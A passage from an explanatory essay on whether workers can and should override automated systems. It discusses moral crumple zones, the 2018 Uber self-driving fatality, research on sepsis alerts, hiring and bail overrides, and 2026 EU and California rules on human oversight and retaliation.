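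Even if UnitedHealth's answer is accurate and people make the decision, they have little room to override the software if they have to stay within five hours of its prediction.

### The moral crumple zone

When an automated system fails, the employer can also blame whoever was nearest to it. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) compares this person to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver. The operator bears the moral and legal responsibility, which protects the technology and the company behind it. Elish's examples include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France flight 447. Public accounts of both emphasised the operators' errors over the design of the systems they were struggling to understand.

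In 2018, a self-driving test car owned by Uber hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. The safety operator, Rafaela Vasquez, was supposed to take over if the car made a mistake, but was looking at a phone. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but failed to classify her correctly. Uber had also switched off the vehicle's built-in emergency braking while its own software was driving, and had reduced the crew from two people to one.

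The board named Vasquez's inattention as the probable cause. It also listed contributing causes, including Uber's poor oversight of its operators and failure to deal with their complacency about the automation. Prosecutors found no basis for charging the company. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

Elish's idea fits the outcome better than the whole story, because Vasquez had a working brake pedal and a clear duty to watch the road, and so deserved some of the blame. But Uber chose to have one person watch the road for hours while almost nothing happened, and people are bad at that. The case also shows a limit of punishing people for following a machine when it is wrong. In theory, sanctions give people a reason to check the machine, but the risk of a criminal conviction didn't keep Vasquez's eyes on the road.

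Elish writes about who gets blamed after something goes wrong, and her argument doesn't establish how people behave beforehand. Expecting blame might lead them to protect themselves. For example, a nurse who expects to be blamed for any bad outcome may want a record of having followed the protocol, even when it seems wrong for the patient.

### Why an employer might limit overrides

Employers have decent reasons for restricting overrides. One is consistency, since two patients with the same symptoms shouldn't get different care because of who is on shift. Another is safety, because a worker in a hurry should not be able to switch off a sensor that stops a robot when somebody enters its workspace. An override that stops a machine usually does less damage than one that keeps it running, so it makes sense to let workers stop machines freely and restrict only the overrides that keep them running.

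Speed can also matter more than being right every time. *Time to Treatment and Mortality during Mandated Emergency Care for Sepsis* (Seymour et al., 2017) covered about 49,000 patients in New York. Each extra hour taken to complete a set of basic treatments was associated with 4% higher odds of death. The study was observational, but it gives hospitals a reason to worry about nurses who wait and see.

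How strict a rule should be depends on how accurate the alert is and what people must do in response. Wong and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, found that only 12% of the patients one model flagged had sepsis. With 88 false alarms for every 12 real ones, testing every flagged patient is still better than testing none if missing a case does more than about seven times as much harm as an unneeded blood test, which it very likely does. But if an experienced nurse is 99% sure that a patient doesn't have sepsis, missing a case would have to do 99 times as much harm as an unneeded test to justify testing that patient. And if the protocol calls for a treatment that could itself injure the patient, as in Hart's account, the case for a blanket rule is much weaker.

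Evidence from real workplaces also supports the employer. People in Bartlett and McCarley's laboratory experiments overrode a good aid too often, and managers seem to do the same. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) studied 15 companies that used a computerised test to rank applicants for low-skilled service jobs. Managers who more often hired against the ranking had workers who left sooner. If the managers had been using good information that the test lacked, their exceptions should have improved the results.

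But some people do override well. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) compared judges' bail decisions with an algorithm's recommendations. When they overrode the algorithm, 90% of the judges did worse than it would have, and 10% did better. A rule against overrides would therefore improve most judges' decisions but lose the skill of the few who override well. An employer with enough records could give more freedom to people whose past overrides turned out well. However, most workers probably override too rarely for anyone to tell skill from luck, and counting their failures would again put pressure on them to agree with the machine.

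### European protections in December 2026

The EU's AI Act explicitly addresses over-reliance in its rules for "high-risk" systems, which include many used to manage staff. The European Commission's *Article 14* page requires these systems to be designed so that human overseers can understand their limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse their output, and stop them. The Commission's *Article 26* page requires deployers, including employers that use such systems, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

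Neither duty applies yet. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as those used in employment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. A duty to support staff's understanding of AI already applies, but the same regulation softened it, and employers don't have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

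Even when the rules apply, Article 14 won't forbid an employer to punish someone for using the override. A company could install a working stop button and hold each use against the worker at the annual review. A court might decide that a worker punished for overriding lacks the "authority" that Article 26 demands, but this isn't explicit in the article. In *Automation bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier make the related criticism that the Act's focus on the companies that provide AI neglects design and context as causes of automation bias. Hourly targets and fear of blame are part of that context.

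The rules for robots have a further gap. The July regulation moved machinery out of the AI Act's direct high-risk requirements. According to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), the European Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027. The AI requirements are due by 2 August 2028. The provisions to carry over include the section with Article 14, so factory robots should eventually need a usable override, but they don't include Article 26's duty to give overseers authority and support. The new requirements will cover AI with a safety function, but not software that only optimises performance. A system that sets how fast robots deliver shelves could therefore fall outside them, although it might still count as high-risk if it evaluates or disciplines workers.

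The EU's Platform Work Directive, which covers companies that organise work such as food delivery through an app, comes closest to protecting a person who overrules an automated system. Companies must give the staff who oversee these systems the authority to override decisions, and the directive protects those staff from dismissal, discipline and other adverse treatment for doing that job. *A window of opportunity at risk* notes that people must also make or review decisions with major consequences for working conditions.

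Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. Szabová (2026), in *Czech Republic progresses implementation of the Platform Work Directive*, described progress in August as slow, with key Czech provisions expected on 1 January 2027. Germany was still drafting its law in May, according to DLA Piper's *Germany moves forward on transposing the Platform Work Directive (update)* (2026), and did not plan to extend the rules beyond platform work. Without national law, an employee of a private company generally can't enforce a directive against the employer. The protection for overrides also covers only the platform's oversight staff. It doesn't cover a courier who ignores the app's route because the road is icy, nor does it cover a warehouse worker or a nurse.

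### Clinicians' overrides in US law

On 30 September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 1979, which requires hospitals and clinics to take "reasonable steps" to let licensed staff exercise independent judgment when AI informs a patient's care. The text in GovBuddy's *AB 1979* (2026) has no clause against retaliation, so a nurse disciplined for overriding an alert would have to rely on other laws. Most California laws signed in 2026 take effect on 1 January 2027.

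Hospitals had opposed an earlier version that required them to "ensure" independent judgment. The California Hospital Association argued that an institution would be answering for something only the individual clinician can do. That would be the reverse of the moral crumple zone. The objection is fair when applied to a duty over how clinicians think, but weaker when applied to a ban on punishing overrides, because hospitals control whether they punish.

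A second bill contained such a ban, and Newsom vetoed it the same day. The text in GovBuddy's *AB 2575* (2026) would have stopped employers from retaliating against staff "based solely on" their overriding or relying on a clinical AI system. It protected both choices, so it would not have pushed staff toward either. Because of the word "solely", an employer could still have retaliated by giving a second reason, real or invented.

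Newsom objected that the bill would require the state's labor commissioner to decide questions of clinical standards, according to Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026). The bill tried to avoid this by saying that the commissioner need not determine whether a worker had met the standard of care. The objection still has some force, because it is hard to tell without judging the care whether a hospital punished a nurse for overriding the software or for treating a patient poorly.

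The same bill, AB 2575, would have limited one legal way for companies to use clinicians as a moral crumple zone. A company whose AI harms a patient can argue that a clinician's failure to override it was a "superseding cause", a later event that relieves the company of responsibility. The bill would have barred that defence, though a company could still have argued that the clinician shared the fault. National Nurses United supported the bill partly to keep companies from scapegoating the worker who used the tool. California already bars developers and users of AI from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously, which gives defendants more reason to blame the clinician while the superseding-cause defence remains available.

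Another new California law stops employers from relying only on AI when they discipline or fire someone, according to the Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026). A manager can still read the software's recommendation and agree with it. Legislators removed an appeals process, workers' right to sue to enforce the law, and coverage of contractors, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *On AI, Newsom Gives Labor Only Some of What It Demanded* (2026). The law does not protect a worker if a person decides to dismiss them for refusing a robot's instruction.

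Several states regulate insurers' software. Holland & Knight (2026) describe an Alabama law, in force since 1 October 2026, that applies when insurers use AI to approve treatment in advance. It requires them to base decisions on the patient's own history and circumstances. This protects patients from decisions based on averages, but it doesn't protect a case manager whose rating depends on staying close to a prediction.

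No federal law specifically protects clinicians' overrides. The U.S. Congress' *Right to Override Act* (2025) would do so, and PolicySoup's *S. 2997 (119th) Bill Overview* lists its provisions as including a ban on adverse employment action, training for staff and a committee with worker representatives. The bill went to a Senate committee in October 2025, and the tracking site Modern Action had recorded no further action by mid-2026. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless it passes first. Even if it passed, records of overrides could still be disclosed in malpractice cases, according to congress.wiki's *Right to Override Act*, so a clinician protected from dismissal could still have an override used against them in court.
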